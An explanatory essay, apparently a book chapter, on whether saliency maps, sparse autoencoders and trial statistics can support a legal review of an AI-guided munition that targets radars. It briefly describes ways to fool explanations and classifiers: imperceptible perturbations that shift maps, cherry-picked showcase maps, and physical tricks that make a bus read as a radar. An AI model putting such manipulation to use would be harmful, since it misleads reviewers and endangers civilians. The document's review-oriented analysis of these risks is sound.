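DARPA's planners saw a tradeoff between performance and explainability, in which neural networks were the most accurate and least explainable models and simple decision trees were the reverse. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disagrees with this starting point. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that adding explanations to opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm, and that developers should build models that people can interpret from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting, and argues that high-stakes decisions probably never require a black box. According to the paper, most developers do not try to build an interpretable alternative.

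The argument is that an explanation like LIME's is a second, simpler model that imitates the network. If it matched the network on every picture, it could replace the network. Since it doesn't, there must be pictures for which it gives the wrong reason for the network's output, and the user usually can't tell which ones.

Rudin's argument is strongest for data in which each input has a meaning of its own, such as a person's age or number of previous convictions. A short scoring rule can combine a few of these inputs, and anyone can read it. The brightness of a single pixel in a photograph has no such meaning, so nobody could write a readable rule for recognising a radar from 120,000 pixels.

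Rudin nevertheless includes computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could replace opaque ones. Prototype networks are partly interpretable. They compute their score from the similarities they display, which is a clear advantage over an explanation added later. But ordinary neural-network layers compute those similarities, so an engineer can see that two image patches match but not whether they match in shape, colour or texture. For images, Rudin's argument therefore holds more for the last step of the calculation than for the earlier steps.

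Even that much would be useful in a weapon. An engineer could look through the munition's prototypes, notice that three show levelled ground, and remove them before the legal review, much as an officer can delete an entry from a radar-homing missile's library. Some researchers are doing similar work with radar images. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) presents a target recogniser designed to show its reasoning and reports that it is also accurate. A force ordering a new weapon could reasonably ask for such a design, but to use it in munitions it already has, it would have to replace their networks.

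### Finding features inside ordinary networks

Another line of research tries to explain ordinary networks by studying their internal workings. The main obstacle is that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks store more patterns than they have units by spreading each pattern over many units.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this. It takes the list of unit outputs at one layer, x, and converts it into a much longer list, z, in which nearly all the entries are zero. It then rebuilds x from z. In outline:

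z = max(0, Wx + b), x̂ = Vz + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z), where x̂ is the rebuilt list, S(z) is a penalty for using many entries of z at once, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Each entry of z is a candidate "feature", which researchers usually name by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

They can also switch a feature off and see how the output changes. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in a model processing an image of a blue jay, its answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. When they suppressed a "sand" feature in a beach scene, the model relabelled the sand as earth or water and left its other labels largely unchanged. Engineers could suppress a "levelled ground" feature in the munition's network and check whether the 0.88 fell.

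Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, extracted 32,000 features from DINOv2, a widely used vision model. Some of the most important features for recognising objects, which they call "Elsewhere" features, are active everywhere except on the object but disappear when the object is removed from the picture. These features can make a heat map misleading. If the area around the radar truck lit up on the heat map, engineers might conclude that the network relied on the ground, when the signal depended on the truck. Removing the truck from the picture would show whether the signal depended on it.

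There are too many features, 32,000, to name by hand. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that the usual way of naming them may fail when a feature is not tied to one spot in the picture. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) presents a different, automated method, which feeds a blank white image to a vision-language model, artificially switches on one feature, and prompts the model to describe the image.

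It is still unclear how to tell whether a feature means what its name suggests. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matching features responded. Very large sets of features could do worse on this test than moderately sized ones. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that established measures of interpretability correlated neither with one another nor with a score the researchers had checked in a user study. Buyers therefore can't yet simply require a minimum interpretability score in a procurement contract.

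No one seems to have published a study applying sparse autoencoders to a military target-recognition network, although armed forces may be applying them in secret. Sharma's work on aircraft photographs comes closest. He trained a network to distinguish 70 families of aircraft, which it did with 92.2 per cent accuracy, and extracted features that mostly responded to recognisable parts such as landing gear, cabin windows and biplane struts. None of the eight features he examined closely responded to only one kind of thing. For example, one that mainly responded to rear landing gear sometimes responded to engines too.

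Sharma then tested whether these features affected the network's answer. Blurring the area around the spot where a feature was most active changed the answer in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 4.5 per cent for a random area of the same size. Switching off the feature throughout the picture never changed the answer. The features identified parts of the picture that affected the answer, but the network's evidence was spread over so many features that the answer did not depend on any single one.

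If the munition's network works in a similar way, its engineers should not expect to find a single "antenna" feature that explains every attack. They could still use the features to list things the network may be responding to, including some that nobody had thought to test, then photograph each one in the desert with no radar present.

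## How to check whether an explanation is faithful

Suppose the engineers send the lawyer an attribution map for the picture that scored 0.88. The map is bright over the antenna and dark over the ground, as everyone hoped. It is evidence about the munition only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what the network computed. An unfaithful map can still look sensible, because people tend to judge a map by where they would have looked themselves.

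Engineers can't check a map by comparing it with a correct one, because they don't already know what the network relied on. They have to test it indirectly. They change something that should alter a faithful map, or something that shouldn't, and see whether the map changes.

### Randomising the weights

A saliency map that describes what a network has learned should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the pixels. After each step they made a new map of the same picture and measured how much it resembled the original map. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of their training pictures but could only guess at new ones, so their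 maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did a version of Grad-CAM that uses it. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the layers. The maps from both failed methods hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks the outlines in any picture and needs no training.

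In an integrated gradients map of a junco, a small bird, viewers could still make out the bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the pattern of positive and negative values lost all relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers changed. The bird stays visible because the formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, which puts the image into the map whatever the weights are. The outline of an antenna on such a map may therefore come only from the photograph.

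*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's outcome depends on the pictures. With pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. That is a fair objection to rejecting a method for every purpose because of one test, but the lawyer only needs to know how the method behaves on the munition's own network and pictures, where the test is easy to repeat. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies it to networks that draw boxes around objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it on a newer kind of image network. The test is also worth running on methods with good results elsewhere, because some of them fail it, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review.

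A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights, not that it describes them correctly. A useless method that highlighted a different random corner for every set of weights would also pass.

### Deleting what the map marks as important

If the map is right, covering the areas it highlights most brightly should lower the score more than covering other areas does. An engineer covers the brightest tenth of the map on the picture itself, runs the network again, and then repeats this with random tenths. Suppose covering the brightest tenth lowers the munition's score from 0.88 to 0.35, while covering random tenths lowers it to 0.80 on average. The map has then highlighted something that matters to the score. Sharma's comparison of blurred areas in aircraft photographs worked in much the same way.

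Blacking out parts of an image can give misleading results because the network was not trained on images with parts missing. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues used MSTAR radar images of military vehicles and blacked out the vehicle, its radar shadow or the surrounding clutter, in every combination. With only the clutter visible, their network still identified the ZIL-131, a Soviet lorry, in 97 per cent of cases. The network may have recognised the lorry by the clutter, but Belloni and colleagues raise another possibility, that it picks "ZIL" whenever its classification is uncertain. A black patch over the munition's antenna could mislead in the same way, by lowering the score because the patch looks odd.

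Engineers can fill the hole with something more natural, such as ground texture. They can also train a new network on covered pictures, as Shaya did, but the result describes the new network, not the one in the weapon. Real photographs avoid both problems, which is why the lawyer's trial with a radar parked on grass is so useful.

When a map passes a deletion test, the engineer knows that the marked area affects this score, but not which of the area's properties affects it. The unmarked areas may still contain a cue that the model could use instead.

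### Planting a spurious cue

Researchers can get around the lack of a correct map by deliberately building a fault into a network. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In one experiment, they trained a network to sort hand X-rays by age group and stamped a hospital's tag, "MGH", on the training images of children before puberty. In other experiments, they added stripes or blurred the background.

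They then checked that the cue had worked by adding it to pictures from other classes. If the network moved more than 85 per cent of these pictures to the marked class, they counted it as relying on the cue. If it moved fewer than 10 per cent, they counted it as normal.

They compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the cue, using a similarity score on which 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. For the tag on hand X-rays, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so the maps highlighted the tag. But they also highlighted it when the network did not rely on it. On the dog photographs, maps of normal networks scored 0.73 to 0.81, against 0.71 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag. With plain gradients, the normal network's maps scored higher, at 0.76 against 0.71. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

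False alarms matter to a reviewer too. If the munition's map highlights the levelled ground when the network doesn't rely on it, the lawyer might restrict the weapon unnecessarily, or the engineers might spend months trying to fix a fault that doesn't exist.

A real reviewer also has no list of planted cues to look for. The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For networks that relied on a planted cue, the median rating from people who had not been warned about cues was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them more hesitant, but not enough to reject the network. Among people who had been warned, the median was still 3 with attribution maps and fell to 2 only with a concept test,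 which measured the effect of the cue by name. Even the concept test worked poorly on the blur.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees with part of this and argues that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown cues. It proposes a single measure for comparing how well all kinds of explanation do this. Maps may well contain more information than people get from them. But both studies could compare networks with and without the cue, while the lawyer has only one network and no copy known to be free of the cue.

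The munition's engineers could run a small version of the experiment. They might paste a white square into the corner of every training picture of a radar, train a copy of the network, and confirm that the copy scores a lorry with the square as a radar. Then they could check whether their explanation method finds the square. If it does, they know the method can find a small, visible cue that they were looking for. They still wouldn't know whether it could find a cue like desert haze, which covers the whole picture and has no edges.

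### Repeating the map under small changes

A useful explanation should change little under slight sensor noise, because a munition's camera never takes quite the same picture twice. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network's classifications stayed the same. However, for all three explanation methods they tested, on average fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 pixels originally ranked most important remained in the top 1,000.

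They also searched for changes, too faint for a person to notice, that would alter the map but not the network's answer. In a picture of a trailer truck, they shifted the map's focus from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients were the hardest to manipulate, but it was still possible. A manufacturer could in principle use the same trick to produce reassuring maps for a few showcase pictures, so the lawyer, not the manufacturer, should choose the pictures.

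The 30 per cent figure matters less for a legal review than it might seem. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. If the brightest pixels move from one edge of the antenna to the other, the answer to the lawyer's question doesn't change. It makes more sense to add noise to each picture 50 times and count how often the antenna remains the brightest part of the map.

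An unstable map may still be faithful. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the gradients are correct both before and after the noise, and that the network itself reacts very differently to two nearly identical pictures. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) made gradient maps of handwritten digits much more stable by training the network on deliberately altered pictures. But stability alone is little evidence that a map is faithful, because an edge detector would draw much the same outlines with or without the noise.

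### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some problems with attribution maps are mathematical, and more careful testing won't remove them. Reviewers often want to know whether the score would change if part of the picture changed slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a popular family of methods cannot, in general, predict this better than guessing.

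The proof assumes that the method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's. It also assumes that the method is linear, meaning that if a network adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own contribution. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. The baseline must lie outside the range of small changes in question, as a black image usually does. The network must also belong to a class flexible enough to produce functions made of straight segments, a condition that networks built from max(0, …) units easily meet.

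One input is enough to show the problem. Let x be the brightness of the ground, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a baseline of 0 and a real picture at 0.8. Consider three networks that all score 0.2 at the baseline and 0.6 at the picture:

- Network A rises from 0.2 to 0.6 by x = 0.5 and then stays flat.
- Network B stays at 0.2 until x = 0.7, then climbs steeply through 0.6 at x = 0.8.
- Network C climbs to 1.0 by x = 0.7, then drops steeply through 0.6 at x = 0.8.

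A complete method must give the ground an attribution of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for all three networks. Yet brightening the ground slightly leaves A's score unchanged, raises B's and lowers C's. A lawyer who has only the 0.4 cannot tell which network is in the munition.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that such look-alikes exist for whatever pair of behaviours the reviewer wants to tell apart. Suppose the lawyer uses the map to decide whether a network is sensitive to the ground. Then, taking the worst case over all the networks the assumptions allow,

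chance of flagging a sensitive network + chance of clearing an insensitive one ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, and flagging every network gives 1 + 0 = 1, so the map guarantees no more than a coin toss does.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets to test whether this worst case also arises in practice. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. On tables of data, such as credit applications, simpler methods like plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. On pictures, no method clearly beat guessing.

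These experiments examined single pixels in small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects. They are weaker evidence on a lawyer's question about an antenna that covers thousands of pixels, although the theorem itself extends to groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions if some of the inputs are correlated, which is arguably a more serious problem. But it also proves a positive result for attributions to whole groups of inputs and proposes networks that learn suitable groups during training.

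The theorems leave several uses open. Plain gradients answer the question if the change is small enough. The proof doesn't apply to Grad-CAM or the covering methods, though Bilodeau and colleagues add that nobody has established mathematically when covering methods are reliable. Most importantly, an engineer can skip the map, change the picture and run the network. In one example from Bilodeau and colleagues, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a network responds to a watermark of ten pixels. The test never gives a false positive and detects more than 90 per cent of the networks that do respond, as long as their output can't change too abruptly. At 30 frames a second, the munition's own computer could do this in about 11 minutes.

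Nobody could check every possible change to the ground this way, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Engineers have to choose realistic changes, such as replacing flattened sand with gravel or grass. A map can help them choose where to start.

### Tanks, grass and radar images

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that a story people often tell to warn about spurious cues in weapons probably never happened. In the story, researchers train a network to find tanks in photographs, and it does so perfectly. Then someone notices that the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. In some versions the difference is the time of day. Participants in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, found a version printed in 1992 that already called the story a legend.

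A reviewer can use documented cases instead of the tank legend. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of X-ray scanner. There is also good evidence from radar images of tanks.

Shaya traces the warnings about MSTAR to 2004 and 2005, when Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods got high scores from ground clutter shared by the training and test images. All the vehicles stood on flat grassland, but *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the height, thickness and moisture of the grass affect its radar echoes, so a method can identify the vehicle from the background.

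In the tests by Belloni and colleagues, hiding the vehicle reduced the network's accuracy to 27 per cent, only slightly below the 33 per cent it reached with the clutter hidden. Accuracy varied widely between vehicles. From the vehicle alone, the network identified the ZSU, an air-defence vehicle, in 99 per cent of cases, but the BTR-70, an armoured personnel carrier, in only 6 per cent. From the clutter alone, it identified the BTR-70 in 70 per cent of cases. A reviewer who checked only the ZSU, the class closest to the munition's targets, would have thought the network was fine. Some of these figures may reflect the network's reaction to black patches, but that can hardly explain why the two vehicles had opposite results.

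Li and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the credit for correct answers among vehicle, shadow and clutter in eight networks. The clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 per cent. In the most accurate network, which scored 98.2 per cent on the test images, clutter received 50 per cent of the credit and the vehicle only 27 per cent. Another network recognised some vehicles even though their own pixels counted against the right answer.

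Shapley values are among the methods covered by the impossibility theorems, so these shares are little help in predicting how the networks would respond to slightly wetter grass. But Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when a whole region disappears. Three regions give only eight combinations, each of which is a deletion test, and a reviewer should ask for those eight scores as well as the shares. The same advice applies to *IRASNet* (2024), which presents a network designed to ignore clutter. The paper uses Shapley-type values to show that the network relies on clutter less than several earlier designs, including some meant to solve the same problem.

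In a November 2026 study, Shaya tested whether newer data or newer networks make the problem go away. The study used ATRNet-STAR, a much larger set of radar images showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. When the vehicles were removed from the images, networks trained on what was left still named the right type 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. Shaya ruled out the position of the blanked-out square as the explanation, because a network shown only that position was right 5.2 per cent of the time.

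Then Shaya trained networks on two plain scenes and tested them on three cluttered ones. Accuracy on complete images was 96.8 per cent in the familiar scenes and 22.8 per cent in the new ones. Networks trained and tested on the vehicle alone reached 30.8 per cent in the new scenes, so the background, which had helped in the familiar scenes, was now misleading. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reported a similar effect even within MSTAR, where two common networks became less accurate as the images included more background.

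A large model pretrained on radar images can still identify many vehicles from the background alone. Shaya compared one such model, SARATR-X, with an ordinary network. Both scored 99.1 per cent on complete MSTAR images, but with only the background, SARATR-X scored 79.2 per cent and the ordinary network 73.3 per cent. Networks with identical test scores can therefore differ in how well they can identify vehicles from the background, and the test scores don't show this.

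The drop in new scenes, and the gain from hiding the background there, are better evidence of what networks use than the background-only figures, because those come from networks retrained on covered images. All these figures come from radar images, while the munition has an ordinary camera. They are therefore a reason to test the munition for the same fault, but they can't be used to estimate how bad it would be.

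### What a map can support in a review file

The lawyer now has to decide what the engineers may write in the review file on the strength of their map.

| Statement about the munition | Can a map support it? |
|---|---|
| "In this picture, the score depends on the area around the antenna." | Yes, if the map changes when the weights do, and if covering that area lowers the score more than covering others. |
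| "The network may be using levelled ground." | Yes, as a reason for a trial. Because of false alarms, it is not yet a finding. |
| "The network recognises radars by their antennas." | Only together with pictures of trucks with the antenna folded, removed or replaced by something else. |
| "The network does not use levelled ground." | No. This needs pictures of radars on other ground, and of levelled ground without radars. |
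| "The network uses no spurious cues." | No. Trials can't establish this either, because they only cover the cues that someone has thought of. |

The file should state the method, the baseline and the version of the weights for each map, since a map of last month's network may not apply to this month's. It should also state who chose the pictures and how many maps the engineers made, because one clear map out of 200 is much weaker evidence than 180 that agree.

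The drilling rig example shows how the maps and the trials can work together. Suppose the engineers make maps of 200 radar pictures, and the upper part of the truck is the brightest area in most of them. The commander still can't tell from the maps whether a steel mast is dangerous, but the engineers can use them to decide what to test. They put a mast, a flat panel and a crane's arm on the same truck in turn, and take several hundred radar pictures of each, on levelled ground and on untouched sand. If the panel often scores above 0.85 and the mast almost never does on either surface, they can add a line to the commander's page: "Responds to flat panels raised above a truck; masts alone rarely trigger it." The test pictures would be the evidence for that line, so the lawyer could approve it even if the maps that prompted the tests turned out to be wrong.

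## How far test results can replace an explanation

If the lawyer can approve a line about flat panels from test pictures alone, a force might ask why it needs explanations at all. Perhaps it is enough that the munition hits radars and nothing else in thousands of trials.

Some medical ethicists argue that good test results can justify using diagnostic software that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies patients' moods. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials proved them wrong. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate system because people can interpret it will lose patients whom the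 more accurate one would have saved. These ethicists add that developers must test a system in the various settings where doctors will use it, regulators should restrict it to the tasks on which it has passed testing, and hospitals should keep checking it as conditions change.

The argument applies quite well to weapons, up to a point. A family in a lorry has more interest in whether the munition will attack them than in whether anyone could explain why. But a test record can also hide a problem. In one well-known case, researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it ranked people with asthma as being at lower risk than average. Hospitals usually send such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment saves them. The network's predictions therefore matched the hospitals' records, but a doctor who used them to decide who could go home might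 have killed people. Defenders of testing reply correctly that nobody had tested the network for that decision, but the odd ranking revealed a problem that the error rate would not have.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against all unexplained medical AI. Whether an opaque autonomous munition is permissible depends largely on how much its test record can prove.

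### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers fly the munition past 3,000 civilian vehicles, one per trial, with the warhead removed. It never starts an attack. If the true rate of false engagements is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the largest p that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

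If a munition makes no false engagements in 3,000 trials, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its false engagement rate is below 0.0998 per cent, or about 1 in 1,000. This means that a munition with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing, which is not the same as a 95 per cent chance that this munition is safe. The true rate could be zero. A single false engagement in the 3,000 trials would have raised the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

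| Clean trials | 95 per cent upper bound | Mistaken attacks the bound allows per 10,000 civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9 per cent | 487 |
| 300 | 1.0 per cent | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | 1 |

The top row matters because an overall figure can hide how few trials were run in one condition. If only 60 of the 3,000 trials took place in snow, the bound for snow is 4.9 per cent, however well the munition did elsewhere. Lowering that bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials in snow. Four kinds of terrain, three of light and three of weather, each with and without camouflage nets, make 72 combinations, and meeting the same standard in each would take about 216,000 trials.

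### When half the detections are wrong

When civilian vehicles far outnumber radars, as in the earlier motorway example, even a low error rate can produce many false detections, and a network with a high accuracy figure can be wrong in most of its detections. Suppose a search area contains 10 radars and 1,000 civilian vehicles, and the munition's network detects 95 per cent of radars and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for radars. On average, it will detect 9.5 radars and mistake 10 civilian vehicles for radars, so just over half of its detections will be wrong. Yet it classifies about 99 per cent of all the vehicles correctly, and a manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure.

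This is easy to miss because test sets usually contain similar numbers of targets and civilian objects. In a test with 100 radars and 100 civilian vehicles, the same network would detect 95 radars and mistake one civilian vehicle for a radar, so 99 per cent of its detections would be right.

For 95 per cent of detections in the search area to be real radars, the network could mistake only about one civilian vehicle in 2,000 for a radar. Showing that it meets this limit would take about 6,000 trials without an error. If the area held one radar instead of 10, it would take 60,000. If the developers instead raised the score threshold until the detection rate fell to 80 per cent and the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, the munition would detect eight of the 10 radars and mistake one civilian vehicle for a radar.

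### Very rare failures

Tests on a range can establish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but not the far lower rates that engineers demand of aircraft controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

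The computer scientists Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior knowledge of a program should believe after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. They put the chance that it will run for a further time t at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten.

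Repairing each fault as it appears helps less and less, because engineers find the frequent faults early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command-and-control system that engineers repaired this way. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

As a shortcut, a manufacturer might add a second network and have the munition attack only when both recognise a radar. If each network mistakes 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a radar and their errors are unrelated, both will mistake the same vehicle only once in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments with separately written programs, the gain in reliability was much smaller than unrelated errors would produce, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. If one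 network mistakes a drilling rig for a radar, the other may well do the same, especially if both were trained on the same photographs.

Nobody expects a munition to be as reliable as an airliner, and military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. There is also no fixed level of reliability beyond which testing becomes useless. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that readers had attributed such a limit to them. The limit depends on the system, the evidence people can collect about it, and how much they know about similar systems.

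Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that anyone who wants very high confidence after a feasible amount of testing must start with strong beliefs about the system and have scientific grounds for them. Bridge engineers have such grounds, because they have a theory of how loads act on steel and know that a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 20. A successful software test gives little such assurance about other cases, because software fails on particular combinations of events that nobody would pick out in advance. A faithful explanation of what a munition's neural network responds to could supply some of the missing grounds, whereas a military force without one has little evidence beyond its trials.

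### Why the field may not match the trials

All the bounds so far assume that the vehicles in the trials are a random sample of those the munition will meet. Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a network was trained or tested and those in which a force uses it, breaks this assumption. More trials of the same kind don't solve the problem. Shaya's networks lost most of their accuracy when moved from familiar scenes to new ones, and more tests in the familiar scenes would not have revealed this. Littlewood and Strigini had the same difficulty with ordinary software, because a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment. They knew of no way to measure the difference between two environments that would let them convert a reliability figure from one to the other.

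Trials can also be less numerous than they look. If testers make 3,000 passes over 30 borrowed lorries, and the munition treats any given lorry the same way every time, they have really run 30 trials, and the bound is 9.5 per cent instead of 0.1. Usually the truth lies somewhere between. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of passes per lorry and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike the results for one lorry are. With 100 passes each and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 passes are worth about 59 independent trials. A clean record doesn't reveal ρ, since every result is the same, so the testers have to borrow more lorries or make a cautious guess.

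The bound describes how often mistakes happen by chance, so it doesn't hold when an enemy causes them deliberately. If a particular sheet of metal on a bus roof makes the weapon classify the bus as a radar, testers might never encounter that combination in 3,000 trials, but an enemy who discovers it can repeat it every day, either to make the other side waste munitions or to stage an atrocity. Testers can employ their own attackers to search for such tricks, but a failed search only shows that the tricks are hard to find and doesn't give an error rate. Bacteria that evolve resistance to a drug pose a comparable problem in medicine, though they don't deliberately look for the drug's weaknesses.

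Simulation can provide far more trials than live testing, but it adds doubt about whether the simulator is accurate. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible" and relies on simulation to fill the gap. A simulator could run 3 million encounters without a failure, which would give a bound of one in a million on the failure rate. If there is one chance in 100 that the simulator leaves out something important, such as glare from a windscreen, that doubt is 10,000 times larger than the bound. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 2011, when cheap computing had made very long test runs possible. With runs that long, the main doubt is about the test set-up, including the method for deciding whether each answer was right. The Pentagon office sensibly wants testers to keep comparing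 simulations with physical tests, but if those tests include only 60 flights in snow, testers have only those 60 flights to check the simulated snow against.

After retraining, the count of failure-free tests must start again. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can add a new fault, and that running the repaired program for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it. The munition's engineers can replay 3,000 stored recordings through a new network in minutes, but they lose this advantage if they keep trying networks until one passes. A network with a true false-engagement rate of 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of completing all 3,000 without a false engagement. If engineers try 20 such networks whose errors are unrelated, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass by luck.

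### American test guidance and the people to apply it

Independent weapons testing is older than AI. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, the service established its test centre in 1951 to put testing of aircraft, missiles and other systems under one organisation and to reduce accidents. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam.

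The US Department of Defense's current guidance on operational testing, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), addresses several of the problems above. Operational testing examines whether a weapon works in realistic conditions. The manual requires an independent set of test data that the developers never see, which makes it much harder to pass by trying one network after another. This set must share no examples with the training data, must include conditions that the training data lacked, and should grow over time. Testers also consider whether compressing a network to fit the weapon's computer affects it, and whether repeated training on the same data produces different networks. Interpretability is one of the factors that inform their judgment of a weapon, along with safety and security. The manual does not yet cover reinforcement learning or generative AI.

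The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) accepts that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its reasons include sensitivity to small changes in input and the "complexity and opacity" of some models, and it warns that these factors undermine testers' ability to generalise from particular tests. The Pentagon's own test specialists therefore treat opacity as a reason to trust a test record less, which counts against the idea that a good record makes opacity irrelevant. A companion volume, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers systems that remove or greatly reduce the role of human operators.

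The February guidebook recommends bringing testers in early and supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematical proof. A proof could show that the munition's software never orders a dive outside the search area, provided the munition's position data is correct. It can't show that the munition attacks only radars, because nobody can define a radar exactly in terms of pixels. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of performance may not match performance in operations, and advises programme offices to keep revising those measures with testers and operators.

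DOT&E, which issued the manual, now has fewer staff to apply it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff and functions that he called redundant, expecting to save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office went from 126 civilian posts, 20 of them vacant, to 30. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the congressional watchdog, reports that the number had risen to 45 by January 2026, and that the office's oversight list fell from 265 weapon programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

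A cheap munition with monthly updates seems a natural candidate for the Pentagon's faster purchasing route, where the testing office has the least coverage. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026, and that its staff feared the armed services might use the route to avoid testing. The office also lost its main outside analysts when a notice ended all their work for it, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. GAO found that the stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months.

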